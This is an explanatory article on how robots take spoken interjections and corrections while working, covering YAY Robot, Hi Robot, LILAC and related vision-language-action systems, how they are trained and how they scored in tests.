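# Human interjections and verbal corrections during robot task execution

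## What does correcting a robot by speech involve?

Correcting a robot by speech means telling it to do something different while it works, and having it adjust without restarting the task. An interjection is anything a person says to a robot during a task that should change what the robot does. A correction is an interjection that says the robot is doing something wrong or should do it differently. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early systems matched a sentence to one of a fixed set of movements preprogrammed by engineers. Most recent systems instead learn their movements from recordings, which lets them do far more but makes it harder to predict how they will respond to a new sentence.

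*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at the robotics company Physical Intelligence in which a robot arm cleared a table after a meal, putting dishes in one bin and trash in another. In one exchange, the arm had picked up a bowl when the person watching said "that's not trash", and the arm put the bowl back down. Explaining this exchange requires most of the field's basic vocabulary.

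### From a sentence to a movement

The software that moves the arm is a learned model called a policy. It maps what the robot senses, and usually an instruction, to what the robot does next. Here the policy takes in camera images (I), the positions of the joints and gripper (q) and a piece of text (ℓ). It outputs an action chunk (A), a short sequence of movements that it predicts all at once and the robot then executes. In symbols, the policy is a probability distribution p(A | I, ℓ, q).

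The policy learns those movements from demonstrations rather than from handwritten instructions. A person records each demonstration by driving the robot through the task by remote control, which is called teleoperation. Training the policy to reproduce these recordings is called imitation learning, and it requires many demonstrations. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that, for a model called RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and workers teleoperated them through tasks more than 130,000 times over 17 months.

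RT-2 was also the first vision-language-action model (VLA). A vision-language model (VLM) is a large language model that also takes images as input, so it can answer questions about a photograph. Further training on robot demonstrations turns a VLM into a VLA, which outputs movements. RT-2 received a request such as "move coke can to Taylor Swift" with a camera image, and returned a string of numbers giving the gripper's next position, angle and opening. After the arm moved a few inches, the model received the same request with a new image. This cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times, until the can reached the singer's photograph.

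A VLA can follow "pick up the cup" if its demonstrations covered similar instructions, but "that's not trash" is harder because it names no movement. Hi Robot therefore uses two policies. The high-level policy, a VLM, takes in the images and the person's words and chooses an atomic command, which is a short instruction for one brief skill, such as "pick up the lettuce". In Hi Robot's demonstrations, each skill generally lasts one to three seconds. A faster low-level policy, a VLA, turns the command and the images into movement. The single distribution above becomes two: p(c | I, ℓ) for the high level, where c is the atomic command, and p(A | I, c, q) for the low level. The low-level policy doesn't receive the person's sentence ℓ, so in the case of the bowl, the high-level policy has to turn "that's not trash" into a command like "put down the bowl". An earlier two-level system, YAY Robot,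 described in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), instead temporarily uses the person's own words as the atomic command.

### What people say to a working robot

People interject to ask for quite different things. To comply, the robot must understand the scene in front of it, the history of the task and the conversation, or its own motion, depending on the request.

The simplest spoken correction is "stop", though Shi and colleagues' YAY Robot also accepts "pardon". A robot can stop without recognizing the objects in its task, but it must track what its arm is doing, because stopping at the wrong moment can make it drop a held object (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *CIRRA*, presents a system for household robots that receive new requests while still carrying out old ones. The system labels each skill by whether the robot may interrupt it immediately, only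 at the next safe point, or only after finishing it. For example, the robot may always stop walking immediately.

A change of task gives the robot a new goal, as when a person asks for the fork instead of the spoon. The robot has to find the fork in the scene and account for the spoon already in its gripper. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes an older system that replaced the original goal and, where necessary, generated steps to undo what the robot had done so far, which requires some record of its earlier actions.

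Often, though, the person wants the new task done as well as the old one, and the robot can't tell from the words alone what to do. Zhang and colleagues built a text-based test of 120 moments when a busy robot receives a request. If the new job is in the room where the robot is already working, the robot should usually fit it into its present sequence; if the job is somewhere else, the robot should queue it. If the request is vague, the robot should ask a question, and in an emergency, or when explicitly told to do the new job first, it should interrupt its current task. Many of the moments come in pairs with almost identical wording but different correct responses, so a system that ignores what the robot is currently doing will get one of each pair wrong.

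Some corrections modify the task by adding a condition or preference, such as "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag", or "I also want some Kitkat" said to a robot out shopping. The robot must keep applying the correction after its next movement, since the condition may concern objects that the arm will not reach for another minute. It also needs the history of the task, because "more" means more than what is already in the bag.

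"That's not trash" corrects a factual mistake. "That" refers to whatever the gripper is holding or moving toward, so the robot needs both the image and its own motion to interpret the word. Shi and colleagues note that a system working from language alone could not do this. The right response also depends on the original request. A robot asked to clear only the trash should put the bowl back on the table, but one asked to clear the whole table should put it in the bin for dishes.

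Other corrections adjust a movement, like "a bit to the left". Cui and colleagues studied these with people who steered a robot arm by joystick while their spoken sentences changed what the joystick did. They separate directional corrections, like "to the left", from referential ones, like "towards the blue marker", which require knowledge of what is on the table. Grammar does not always distinguish the two, since "no, the blue!" refers to an object without naming it, so they had the language model GPT-3 decide for each sentence whether the objects in the scene mattered. Their system interpreted only the latest sentence, so it could not handle "undo that" or "no, the other way", which depend on the history. "Rotate" and "tilt" were also ambiguous, because some users meant the direction from their own point of view and others meant it from the robot's.

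Whether a stopped robot may resume its task depends mostly on what it was told earlier. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a trial in which a person told a humanoid robot walking to an entrance to stop and not to go on until asked. The robot halted, kept the entrance on its list of unfinished tasks, and went there when the person asked it to continue. The comparison system kept walking and reached the entrance before anyone told it to continue. Remembering the suspended task may not be enough if the robot does something else in the meantime. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) considers this problem in navigation, where the robot has to resume the first task from wherever the second one left it, in surroundings that may have changed.

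### Why one instruction at the start is often not enough

*Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives an early explanation of why people don't simply tell a robot everything at the outset. An instruction may fail to convey everything the person intends, and even a very precise one may not tell the robot how to do the task. Someone who wants an object in a particular spot on a table will find it easier to say which way to move it than to specify a coordinate.

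They tested this in simulation. In one task, an agent in a building with six closed rooms had to find an object and carry it to a goal. The instruction, for example "Move green triangle to green square", didn't include the location of either. After each attempt, the agent received a correction naming the first step it had missed, such as "enter the blue room", and tried again. With the instruction alone, it completed 6.6% of the steps. One correction raised that to 46%, and five raised it to 82%. Another agent, which received all five steps in advance, completed 73%. The corrected agent matched it after three corrections and passed it after four, with less information. In a second task, the agent had to push a block towards a target, and the instruction gave only the target's rough location. Five corrections raised the completion rate (the share of the distance that the agent closed) from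 65% to 90%. A policy with the exact coordinates reached 96%.

The content of the correction mattered a great deal. An agent told only things like "you are in the wrong room" was still at 9% after five rounds, while one told the compass direction of the next goal reached 56%. Remembering earlier corrections also mattered. An agent that kept only the most recent correction ended at 63%, and it did worse after two corrections than after one because it tended to forget what it had done and undo its own progress.

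These corrections, however, came between attempts rather than interrupting them. A program composed the corrections from a hand-designed grammar, and the agent could always start over, unlike a robot with a bowl in its gripper.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 participants demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another human. The instructions averaged 9.1 words for single-step tasks and only 15.8 for tasks of three or more steps. Participants spelled out every step of the simplest tasks, but 21% of the steps in the longest ones. People say "clear the table," for example, and expect the listener to know that this includes the cups and plates.

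Current policies handle incomplete instructions badly. In simulated tests by Xu and Wu, π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction named every action, object and destination, and about 15 percentage points less often when it gave only an intention, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour. Even with fully detailed commands, the success rate of a related model, π0-FAST, rose from 8.2% to 19.5% on longer tasks when the commands arrived one at a time instead of in a single prompt. A person who could specify the whole task at the start would therefore still do better to give the instructions in steps.

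A simpler reason to correct a robot after it starts a task is that nobody can list its mistakes in advance. Few people who ask a robot to clear the table would think to add that the bowl is not trash.

### Why a standard VLA has no place for a second instruction

The mechanics of a VLA allow the instruction to change during a task, because the model takes in the text again with every new image, as RT-2 did, and an engineer can swap it between action chunks. The obstacle is the training data. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard format, in which a demonstration is a series of (observation, action, instruction) triples, one for each time step. The observation and action change over the demonstration, but the instruction stays the same.

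A demonstration of 300 time steps contains 300 images, 300 movements and one sentence. According to *APT* (2026), because of this imbalance, the part of the model that produces movements learns to predict them from the images and bypass the language. Park and colleagues similarly suspect that the instruction comes to serve mainly as a label for the task.

A dataset of this kind therefore has no examples in which the command changes to "pick up the fork" while the arm is halfway to the bowl, so the policy cannot learn from it what to do in that case. "That's not trash" is even harder to handle. The policy loses the task if this sentence replaces "clear the table", and if it is added to the end, the policy receives a combination of sentences that its training probably never included. For Hi Robot, Shi and colleagues cut demonstrations into short skills, each with its own command. This does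 expose the low-level policy to changes of command, but mostly where one skill ends and the next begins, whereas people also object partway through a skill.

### Three things that must all work

For a spoken correction to succeed:

1. The robot must understand the words. It has to hear "that's not trash" correctly and work out that "that" is the bowl.
2. It must choose the right command, which might be to put the bowl back on the table or to put it in the bin for dishes.
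3. The motor policy must obey the command, even though the arm is already on its way to the trash.

If each of these worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the correction would succeed about 73% of the time. They also fail separately, so it matters which of them a result measured.

*VITA-E* (2025), a system that listens, speaks and acts at the same time, was weakest at understanding. Its emergency stop worked in every trial and its switches between tasks in 93.3%, and the few failures came from misinterpretation, not from the interruption mechanism. The household system of Zhang and colleagues had the same weakness. It reacted correctly in 74.2% of 120 test moments. Of its 31 errors, 28 began with a misreading of the request, and given a correct reading, it made no errors.

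Even with the same correct interpretation, the best of the other replanning methods produced a correct schedule only 40% of the time when the new request belonged within the current task.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports tests of obedience in which the instruction asked for a different object in plain view. Every policy still usually picked up the original object. The new words changed the model's intermediate predictions but did not control the arm. This is a particular problem for two-level systems. YAY Robot and Hi Robot focus on choosing the next command and assume the low-level policy will obey it, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*. Shi and colleagues do score the choice of command and its execution separately for Hi Robot. Instruction accuracy is the share of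 high-level commands that fit the person's words and the scene, and task progress is the share of objects that end up where they should. A robot can therefore have perfect instruction accuracy even if its arm puts objects in the wrong place.

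## How can a spoken correction change a robot's movement at once?

A correction can enter a robot's control system at several points, and where it enters determines how much the person must still do. Cui and colleagues let a correction change what a joystick does, so the person keeps steering the arm. *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) feeds each new sentence directly into a single fast policy, so the person can guide the robot by speech alone but must keep talking throughout the task. *YAY Robot* (Shi and colleagues) adds a high-level policy that issues its own commands, and the person's words replace a command only when something goes wrong. The joystick and the single policy are now mostly of historical interest, but they help explain why YAY Robot is designed the way it is.

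### Changing what the joystick does

LILAC (Language-Informed Latent Actions with Corrections), a system by Cui and colleagues, comes from research on assistive robot arms, which people with limited mobility may control from a wheelchair. A joystick has two axes, while a gripper can move in three directions and turn in three more. Usually, the joystick controls two of these six movements at a time and the user switches between modes, which makes the work imprecise and tiring.

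LILAC instead learns from demonstrations which combinations of movements are useful for a given instruction. Ten times a second, it calculates

a = Bz

where z is the position of the joystick (two numbers), a is the resulting change in the gripper's position and angle (six numbers), and B is a six-by-two matrix. A small neural network computes B from the instruction and the positions of the arm and the objects. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", for example, pressing down on the joystick brings the gripper to the book. Once the gripper holds the book, pushing up and left carries it to the shelf. When the joystick is centred, z is zero and the arm stays still.

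Small errors add up, and the book may arrive at the shelf slightly crooked. The tilt needed to straighten it may then be missing from both joystick axes. If the user says "tilt down a little bit", LILAC computes a new B from that sentence, and pressing left now changes the gripper's angle. The user still moves the arm with the joystick, and the spoken correction only changes which movements the joystick can produce. Pressing a button cancels the correction and restores the earlier controls.

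This arrangement needs little data. Cui and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations across five tasks, plus a set of corrections that took less than two hours to collect. When GPT-3 classified a correction as independent of the objects in the scene, LILAC did not use information about the scene, so one recorded example of "to the left" could serve for every position of the arm. LILAC also matched each new sentence to the most similar one in its training data, because slight changes of wording could otherwise produce erratic movements.

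Twelve university students tried the system, only four of whom had teleoperated a robot before. Each attempted three of the five tasks, which included opening a drawer by a small knob, sliding a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare, and "watering" a plant with a cup of marbles. They used LILAC, the same kind of joystick control without corrections, and a policy that worked alone. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant for grasping the object, carrying it and finishing the task, but not for reaching the object. Participants preferred LILAC on six of seven survey measures.

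The comparison with the autonomous policy is uneven because 50 demonstrations are far too few for a policy that has to act alone. In one illustrated attempt, the policy knocked over the cup. The comparison with the uncorrected joystick is more informative because both versions learned from the same data. Without corrections, users typically reached the drawer knob or the cup but could not line up the grasp. With corrections, the gripper also stayed closer to the demonstrated paths, where the model's predictions are most reliable.

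Some participants relied too much on corrections. They soon abandoned the controls that came with the original instruction and did most of the task in correction mode, moving the robot one axis at a time. This is close to the mode switching that LILAC was meant to replace, and Cui and colleagues expect it to be frustratingly slow for tasks like making a cup of tea.

### One policy that takes every new sentence

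Lynch and colleagues, then at Google's robotics group, did without the joystick. Five times a second, their policy takes in the last four camera images and the current sentence and outputs the next small movement. A person can replace the sentence at any time, and the new one affects the next movement because the policy has no action chunk to finish or plan to revise.

A policy trained on demonstrations with one instruction each would have trouble with a correction in the middle of a task, for the reasons given earlier. Lynch and colleagues avoided much of that trouble through the way they collected data. Ten operators drove four robot arms for about ten minutes at a time, pushing plastic blocks around a board into lines, shapes and groups without resetting the board between tasks. Afterwards, 64 crowdworkers watched the videos, marked the start and end of 24 actions in each, and wrote a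 command for every action. This produced 299,000 demonstrations, averaging 5.8 seconds each, with 87,000 distinct instructions. Because the demonstrations were cut from continuous work, many began with the arm and blocks wherever the previous action had left them, as happens when somebody interrupts the robot.

Letting the crowdworkers choose the video segments also made their instructions more like the commands that people gave the finished robot. Under 1% of these instructions combined several actions, and 83% directed the arm to a particular object or place, almost the same percentages as for the commands. When researchers cut such videos at random points, the figures were 16% and 47%.

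To estimate how often the policy followed instructions successfully, Lynch and colleagues tested 20 of the 87,000 instructions, chosen at random, ten times each. It succeeded 93.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. They also tested longer goals, such as sorting the blocks by colour or arranging them in a shape, in 60 attempts. The robot reached the goal 85% of the time when a person could speak throughout, but only 25% of the time when the person had to choose all the commands in advance.

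Both conditions used the same policy, so the difference came from the person's ability to see what had happened and respond. That ability matters because a block pushed at a single point slides and turns unpredictably. Live speakers also gave more instructions, an average of 15 compared with 6.5, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of well-timed corrections from the benefit of having more of them. However, nobody could have known in advance which extra commands to include.

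Block pushing is unusually easy to interrupt. The arm moves a plastic rod in a flat plane and never holds anything, so it has nothing to put down before it follows a new command. The person also does all the planning, and a robot that needs 15 instructions to arrange eight blocks would be tedious to use in a kitchen. However, one operator guided four arms at once, because each could finish a short command without supervision.

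Labelling was the limiting factor in the data collection. The operators recorded 2,700 hours of work, but the crowdworkers had labelled only 18% of it by the time Lynch and colleagues trained the policy, even though there were 16 crowdworkers for every robot.

### Replacing the command inside YAY Robot

YAY Robot has a high-level and a low-level policy, so it can work through a long task without anyone speaking. Shi and colleagues built it on ALOHA, a low-cost pair of robot arms with a camera on each wrist, one in front and one above. Its policies are simpler than the VLM and VLA in Hi Robot, and the researchers trained them on recordings of the tasks in the experiments.

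The low-level policy is a modified version of an existing model called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers). It has the same inputs as Hi Robot's low-level policy, and its action chunk A is a series of target positions for the joints of both arms. During training, the policy sees a moment from a demonstration together with the command that the operator was carrying out. It predicts a chunk Â, and training reduces the average of

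L = |Â − A|

over the whole dataset. This is the L1 loss, the total absolute difference between the predicted joint positions and the operator's. The loss measures only how closely the policy reproduces the operator's movements. It includes no separate reward for obeying the words, so this policy too could learn to bypass them.

DistilBERT, a small language model, turns the command into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The policy uses this vector to scale and shift the features it extracts from the images, a technique called FiLM that LILAC also used. Shi and colleagues first tried cross-attention, which uses the sentence to weight different parts of the image, but could not get it to work. Lynch and colleagues had used cross-attention successfully, and in simulation their design took more efficient paths than an older FiLM-based design. The better choice therefore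 seems to depend on the rest of the model.

The high-level policy chooses the commands, and it works from images alone. It receives up to four images from each camera, taken one second apart, because a single image can be ambiguous. When the scoop is near the food containers, for example, both "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" may be reasonable. From these images the policy produces a vector e and compares it with the vector eᵢ of every command in the training data. The probability of each command is

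P(cᵢ) = exp(s(e, eᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(e, eⱼ)/τ)

where s is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a learned number that controls how strongly the policy favours the best match. The training loss is −log P(c\*), where c\* is the command that the operator actually gave. It is small when the policy assigns that command a high probability.

In use, the policy picks the command with the highest similarity, so it can only issue commands that are in the data. It chooses a new command every four seconds, which Shi and colleagues give as the average length of a skill. They also shifted the training targets slightly so that the policy would tend to predict the next skill towards the end of the current one.

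A person's correction bypasses this process. The rule for the command that reaches the low-level policy is

c = ℓ if the person intervenes, and c = cᴴ otherwise

where ℓ is what the person says and cᴴ is the high-level policy's choice. The low-level policy treats both in the same way. A correction therefore does not have to wait for the next four-second decision, and no intermediate model can misinterpret it.

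The drawback is that the person has to say something the low-level policy can act on. "That's not trash" would fail because no part of YAY Robot translates it into a command. The person would have to work out the remedy. Within that limit, the system accepts quite varied language. Shi and colleagues contrast it with RT-H, another 2024 system, which accepted corrections only from a fixed set of spatial movements. YAY Robot's users could say "use the sponge to open the bag wider", and in the trail mix task "I want less" was a usable command.

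When the override ends, the high-level policy goes back to choosing instructions based on the images, with no record of what the person said. Shi and colleagues tried giving it a history of earlier instructions, but it tended to repeat the last one. A standing request such as "no peanuts" would therefore have no lasting effect unless someone repeated it at the right moments or retrained the policy.

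### Recording skills, mistakes and recoveries

The override works only if the low-level policy has learned how to respond to corrections. Shi and colleagues therefore needed separately labelled demonstrations of small adjustments as well as of the main steps. To avoid the slow labelling that had limited Lynch and colleagues, they used live narration. The operator names the next skill into a microphone, for example "pick up the sponge", and then teleoperates the arms to perform it. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the audio, and software matches the text to the recorded movements.

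A policy that imitates everything operators do will also imitate their mistakes. If an operator fumbles a sponge, says "go lower" and then grasps it, the recovery is useful training data but the fumble is not. Finding such errors afterwards would mean rewatching all the video, so Shi and colleagues gave the operators two foot pedals. The operator presses one before narrating an ordinary instruction and the other before a correction. The software can then delete what came just before each correction and keep the recovery.

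The evidence that this filtering helps is modest. Shi and colleagues tested it on a plain version of ACT with no high-level policy. The model packed one item into a bag in 25% of trials when trained on filtered data, compared with 10% when trained on all the data. Filtering raised the success rate by five percentage points for the first and third ingredients in the trail mix task, made no difference for the second, and lowered it by five points for packing two items into the bag. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so five points is one trial. Shi and colleagues also report that training on all the data was less stable and that the robot sometimes behaved oddly in familiar situations.

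An operator's mistakes may differ from a robot's, which creates another gap in the data. To fill it, Shi and colleagues trained a policy, watched it work and noted when an operator wanted to correct it, for example by telling it to adjust its gripper slightly. The operators then recorded demonstrations of those corrections for the next round of training. Much of YAY Robot's responsiveness therefore comes from people anticipating the corrections others would want to give.

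The final dataset for bag packing, the hardest of the three tasks, had 1,170 recorded trajectories. The operators' narration divided them into 41,517 skill segments with 1,054 distinct commands, of which 862 appeared at least three times. Some commands meant the same thing, such as "release the sponge" and "let go of the sponge". DistilBERT gives such phrases similar vectors, which should help the policy treat them alike. When Shi and colleagues replaced the vectors with arbitrary index numbers, performance fell and the high-level policy sometimes made unreasonable choices.

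### "Move to the left", from the microphone to the arm

Shi and colleagues describe corrections such as "move to the left", which a person says when the robot is struggling to grasp something while packing a bag. Suppose the object is the marker pen and the high-level policy has chosen "pick up the sharpie". The low-level policy lowers the gripper slightly too far to the right, so the gripper closes on nothing.

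If nobody speaks, the high-level policy will choose again within four seconds, but it will probably not choose a correction. The training data included many corrections, but before any later fine-tuning the policy rarely used them and mostly chose the main steps of the task. The robot might therefore try the same grasp again from the same bad position.

The person says "stop", and the robot stops. The person then says "move to the left", which replaces "pick up the sharpie" as the command c. DistilBERT converts the new command to a vector, which changes how the low-level policy processes the camera images. The policy now predicts a chunk of joint positions that moves the gripper to the left.

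"Move to the left" doesn't specify a distance or whose left is meant, so the policy has to learn both from the demonstrations. "Left" is whatever direction the operators moved in after saying the phrase, and the distance will resemble the adjustments they made from similar positions. LILAC left the distance to the user, who could release the joystick when the gripper had gone far enough. With YAY Robot, a user who finds the adjustment too small has to speak again.

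After the override, the high-level policy selects its next instruction using new images that show the gripper above the pen. If it selects "pick up the sharpie" again, the low-level policy can repeat the grasp from a better position. The correction does not change either policy's weights, so the robot may make the same mistake with the next bag.

### What live correction gained

Shi and colleagues tested three tasks that need both arms. In bag packing, the robot puts a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag. The tape holder fits with about two millimetres to spare, and the robot may have to squeeze the sponge. In the trail mix task, the robot scoops three ingredients into a bag. In plate cleaning, it picks up a plate and a sponge and wipes off 12 gummy bears, which stand in for stuck food.

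Each evaluation consisted of 20 trials, with each task scored by stage. Later stages depended on earlier ones, so to succeed with three items, the robot had to insert them all and release the bag without anything falling out. In the live-correction trials, people could speak to the robot but not touch it.

| Task | Trajectories | Distinct commands | Success without corrections | Gain from live corrections |
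|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 1,170 | 1,054 | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for three | 25 to 50 points |
| Trail mix | 317 | 104 | 55% for one ingredient, 35% for two, 20% for three | 30 to 45 points |
| Plate cleaning | 265 | 33 | 85% for picking up plate and sponge, 60% of gummy bears removed | 15 to 25 points |

The gains are in percentage points, and each range covers the stages of one task. The improvement "from 15% to 50%" in the paper's introduction is the range of gains across all three tasks, not a rise from one success rate to another.

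Live speech helped at every stage. The gains were smaller in plate cleaning, partly because the robot already picked up the plate and sponge in 85% of trials. In bag packing, the robot never packed all three items without help. Corrections were especially useful in situations the demonstrations had not covered well, such as when the pen slid underneath the transparent bag or an object caught on its opening. In the trail mix task, people could also intervene before a mistake by telling the robot to adjust the scoop or the bag before it poured, because it could not recover nuts that had landed on the table.

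With 20 trials, the exact figures are uncertain. Ten successes in 20, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 70%. But the improvement appeared in all three tasks, so it is unlikely to be luck.

It is harder to know how well the result would carry over to new users. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, which is encouraging. However, operators from this group had also recorded the demonstrations, so they presumably had a good idea of which phrases would work. The study also had no condition in which people could only say "stop" and let the robot try again, so some of the benefit may have come from the pause.

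### Why the right command was not always enough

Shi and colleagues also tested the robot without a person choosing its commands. A fixed script, based on the best command sequence they had seen in earlier runs, did up to 30 points worse than the learned high-level policy. The script continued to the next step whether or not the last one had worked.

The researchers then tried GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time. Every four seconds, it received images from the four cameras and picked one of 50 useful commands for bag packing, including corrections such as "move to the left" and "wiggle". It usually made two or three sensible choices before it failed to track the scene. In one case, it incorrectly identified the sponge as picked up when it was still on the table, and chose "put the sponge in the bag". After a person pointed out the error, it chose "lower the gripper", though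 the gripper was already touching the table. Clearer phone photographs did not solve the problem.

This result is from 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4V. Shi and colleagues concluded only that a VLM without training on robot data was not yet reliable enough to serve as the high-level policy. GPT-4V could describe a plausible plan, but it had not been trained on what these arms could do or how a failed grasp looked through their cameras. The result does not rule out VLMs in general, and Hi Robot uses one as its high-level policy.

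A person watching the robot largely avoids both problems. Shi and colleagues therefore treat live human correction as close to the best possible high-level policy, and call it an "oracle". Yet success with the oracle was, in their words, "far from perfect". In the table, success at packing three items started at 0%, and no stage of bag packing gained more than 50 points, so the robot must have failed to pack all three in at least half of the trials, even with someone correcting it.

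Shi and colleagues attribute the failures that remain when a person chooses suitable commands to the low-level policy, since choosing better commands would not help much. The policy must respond to more commands and carry them out more accurately. They also cite the results of later fine-tuning on the recorded corrections, after which the robot working alone came fairly close to its performance with a person. This suggests that both were approaching a limit set by the low-level policy's skills.

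The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Shi and colleagues did not score the person's choices separately from the robot's execution, though they later did for Hi Robot. Some failures may have come from people choosing the wrong correction or speaking too late. When saving corrections for training, the system also kept the two seconds before each intervention to allow for human reaction time, which is enough time for a robot to drop a pen or spill a scoop of nuts.

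The low-level policy limits what this kind of correction can achieve. "Move to the left" can put the gripper in a better position, but the low-level policy still has to make the grasp. If it cannot insert a tape holder with two millimetres of clearance, telling it to try again will not help.

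## How does Hi Robot interpret an interjection?

YAY Robot's override cannot handle "that's not trash" because the phrase doesn't name a movement. "I'm allergic to pickles" could even backfire as a command, since "pickles" is the part the low-level policy is most likely to have learned, and the robot should leave the pickles alone.

The right response also depends on when the person speaks. A robot reaching for a pickle should take something else, and one already holding a pickle should put it back. If the robot is still laying out the bread, it should carry on and skip the pickles when it gets to them. Hi Robot's high-level policy uses both the scene and the person's words to choose the next step.

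### What each policy receives

Hi Robot's high-level policy, p(c | I, ℓ), chooses an atomic command c based on the camera images I and the person's words ℓ. Its low-level policy, p(A | I, c, q), then uses the command, the images and the joint positions q to produce an action chunk A. The high-level policy doesn't need q because it doesn't plan movements, and the wrist camera shows what the gripper is holding. The only language the low-level policy receives is a command such as "pick up 1 slice of tomato", so it doesn't have to infer what an allergy implies.

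Shi and colleagues point out that a request the low-level policy already understands could be passed to it directly (c = ℓ), as YAY Robot does during an override. The extra model is useful when the request is too complex or unfamiliar for the low-level policy, or when it depends on an exchange with the user.

Both policies start from the same VLM, PaliGemma-3B, which has about three billion parameters. The low-level policy is π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that adds a component for producing continuous movements. The high-level policy still produces text. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives a reason for using a VLM at both levels. Training on web data already teaches a VLM to answer questions about pictures, and "which object should the robot grasp next to clean the table?" is such a question. A model that goes directly from a request to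 joint movements has less opportunity to use that training.

YAY Robot's high-level policy selects a command from a list, while Hi Robot's writes its command word by word. This makes Hi Robot more flexible, but it could also write a command that the low-level policy has never learned.

Neither formula includes earlier images or earlier commands. That is usually fine for a sandwich, because the current image shows which ingredients are already on it. It would work less well for a task whose progress is hidden, such as counting scoops of sugar into an opaque jar. A lasting condition like the pickle allergy also has to remain in ℓ, or the policy will no longer have that information a second later. Shi and colleagues do not explain exactly how ℓ combines the original request with later interjections.

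### When the high-level policy runs

The low-level policy produces action chunks at a high rate. The high-level policy is slower, but it can run less often because the best next step rarely changes within a fraction of a second. Shi and colleagues considered having the system detect when each command was complete before choosing another, but they found that a simpler rule worked well. The high-level policy runs again after one second, or immediately if the user says something.

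Since a skill generally lasts one to three seconds, the policy often chooses the same command two or three times in a row. This repetition helps because, if the policy misjudges the scene once, it can choose again a second later, perhaps before the arm has done much.

Shi and colleagues state that an intervention triggers Hi Robot's high-level policy at once. *VITA-E* instead states that Hi Robot takes a new instruction into account only after finishing the current atomic step, but Shi and colleagues are the better authority on their own system. There is a separate delay before the new command reaches the arm.

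The user speaks into an ordinary clip-on microphone, and Whisper transcribes the words on a local computer. The high-level policy may include a spoken reply in its output, such as a confirmation or a clarification. Software sends the reply to a speech synthesizer and passes only the command, such as "open gripper", to the low-level policy. The person can learn from the reply how the robot interpreted the request, but the arm may still fail to carry it out.

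Some interjections suspend the task. After "leave it alone", for example, the user can signal the robot to return to its previous command. This gives the user more control over when the robot resumes than YAY Robot did, but the user has to remember to give the signal. Shi and colleagues do not discuss conditions such as an allergy, which should outlast any signal to continue.

### "That's not trash", step by step

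The exchange about the bowl shows how these parts work together. Shi and colleagues recorded the commands below during the robot's run.

1. The person asks, "can you clean up only the trash, but not dishes?" The robot picks up a plastic container and throws it away.
2. The high-level policy chooses "pick up plastic bowl". This is a mistake in the choice of command, and the low-level policy carries it out correctly.
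3. The person says "that's not trash". Whisper transcribes the sentence, and its arrival triggers the high-level policy without waiting for the rest of the second.
4. The high-level policy receives the sentence along with new images, which show the bowl in the gripper. "That" must therefore be the bowl. Since the person wanted only the trash cleared, the bowl belongs on the table.
5. The policy outputs an apology and the command "open gripper". The speech synthesizer plays the apology, and the low-level policy receives the command.
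6. The low-level policy predicts a chunk of movements that opens the gripper and releases the bowl.
7. At a later update, the high-level policy chooses "pick up chip bag" and then "put it in trash", which returns the robot to the original task.

"Open gripper" is the right command only because the gripper is still over the table. If the person had spoken two seconds later, when the bowl was above the trash bin, the same command would have dropped the bowl into the trash. The high-level policy would have needed to move the arm back first, and it could have determined this only from the images.

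In other runs, Hi Robot inferred movements that the person's words did not name. When the person said "leave it alone" about a chopstick, the command was to put the chopstick on the table. "Ok this is all I want", said over an open sandwich, led the robot to add the top slice of bread. In the grocery task, "alright, let's go" led to a series of commands to take the basket by its handles and put it on a table.

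### Generating interjections that nobody recorded

To learn to make such inferences, the high-level policy needs examples that pair a scene and a person's words with the right command. Teleoperated demonstrations provide the scenes and commands but few of the words, because an operator clearing a table has no reason to say "that's not trash". YAY Robot could learn only the corrections that its operators had recorded.

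Shi and colleagues started with moments for which they already had a suitable command, the skill that the operator performed next. They then had a large VLM write something a person might have said to prompt that skill.

The process starts with recordings of whole tasks, labelled only with a goal such as "make a sandwich". The researchers cut these into short skills with labels like "pick up one piece of lettuce", and used simple rules to extract small movements, such as "move the right arm to the left", from the raw motion data. The VLM then generated a request or interjection ℓ and a spoken reply u, according to

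p(ℓ, u | I, c₀, …, cₜ₋₁, cₜ, P)

where I is the images at that moment, c₀ to cₜ₋₁ are the skills that the operator had already performed, cₜ is the skill to explain, and P is a written prompt describing the task.

Left to itself, a VLM might keep writing minor variations on "please pick up the lettuce". The prompt P therefore specifies different types of scenario:

- In a *negative task*, the user tells the robot what not to do, as in "don't add tomatoes".
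- In a *situated correction*, the user adjusts an earlier instruction in response to what has happened so far.
- A *specific constraint* is a condition such as a dietary requirement.

The prompt also varies the type of reply, which may be a simple confirmation, a clarification or a response to an error.

Suppose an operator has put lettuce on a slice of bread, and the next skill is "pick up 1 slice of tomato". For a specific constraint, the VLM might generate a pair that Shi and colleagues give as an example, the request "Can you make a sandwich for me? I'm lactose intolerant" and the reply "Sure, I won't put cheese on it". The resulting training example has the images and the request as input, and the reply and "pick up 1 slice of tomato" as output. The command is correct for someone who can't eat cheese, even though the operator wasn't avoiding cheese when reaching for the tomato.

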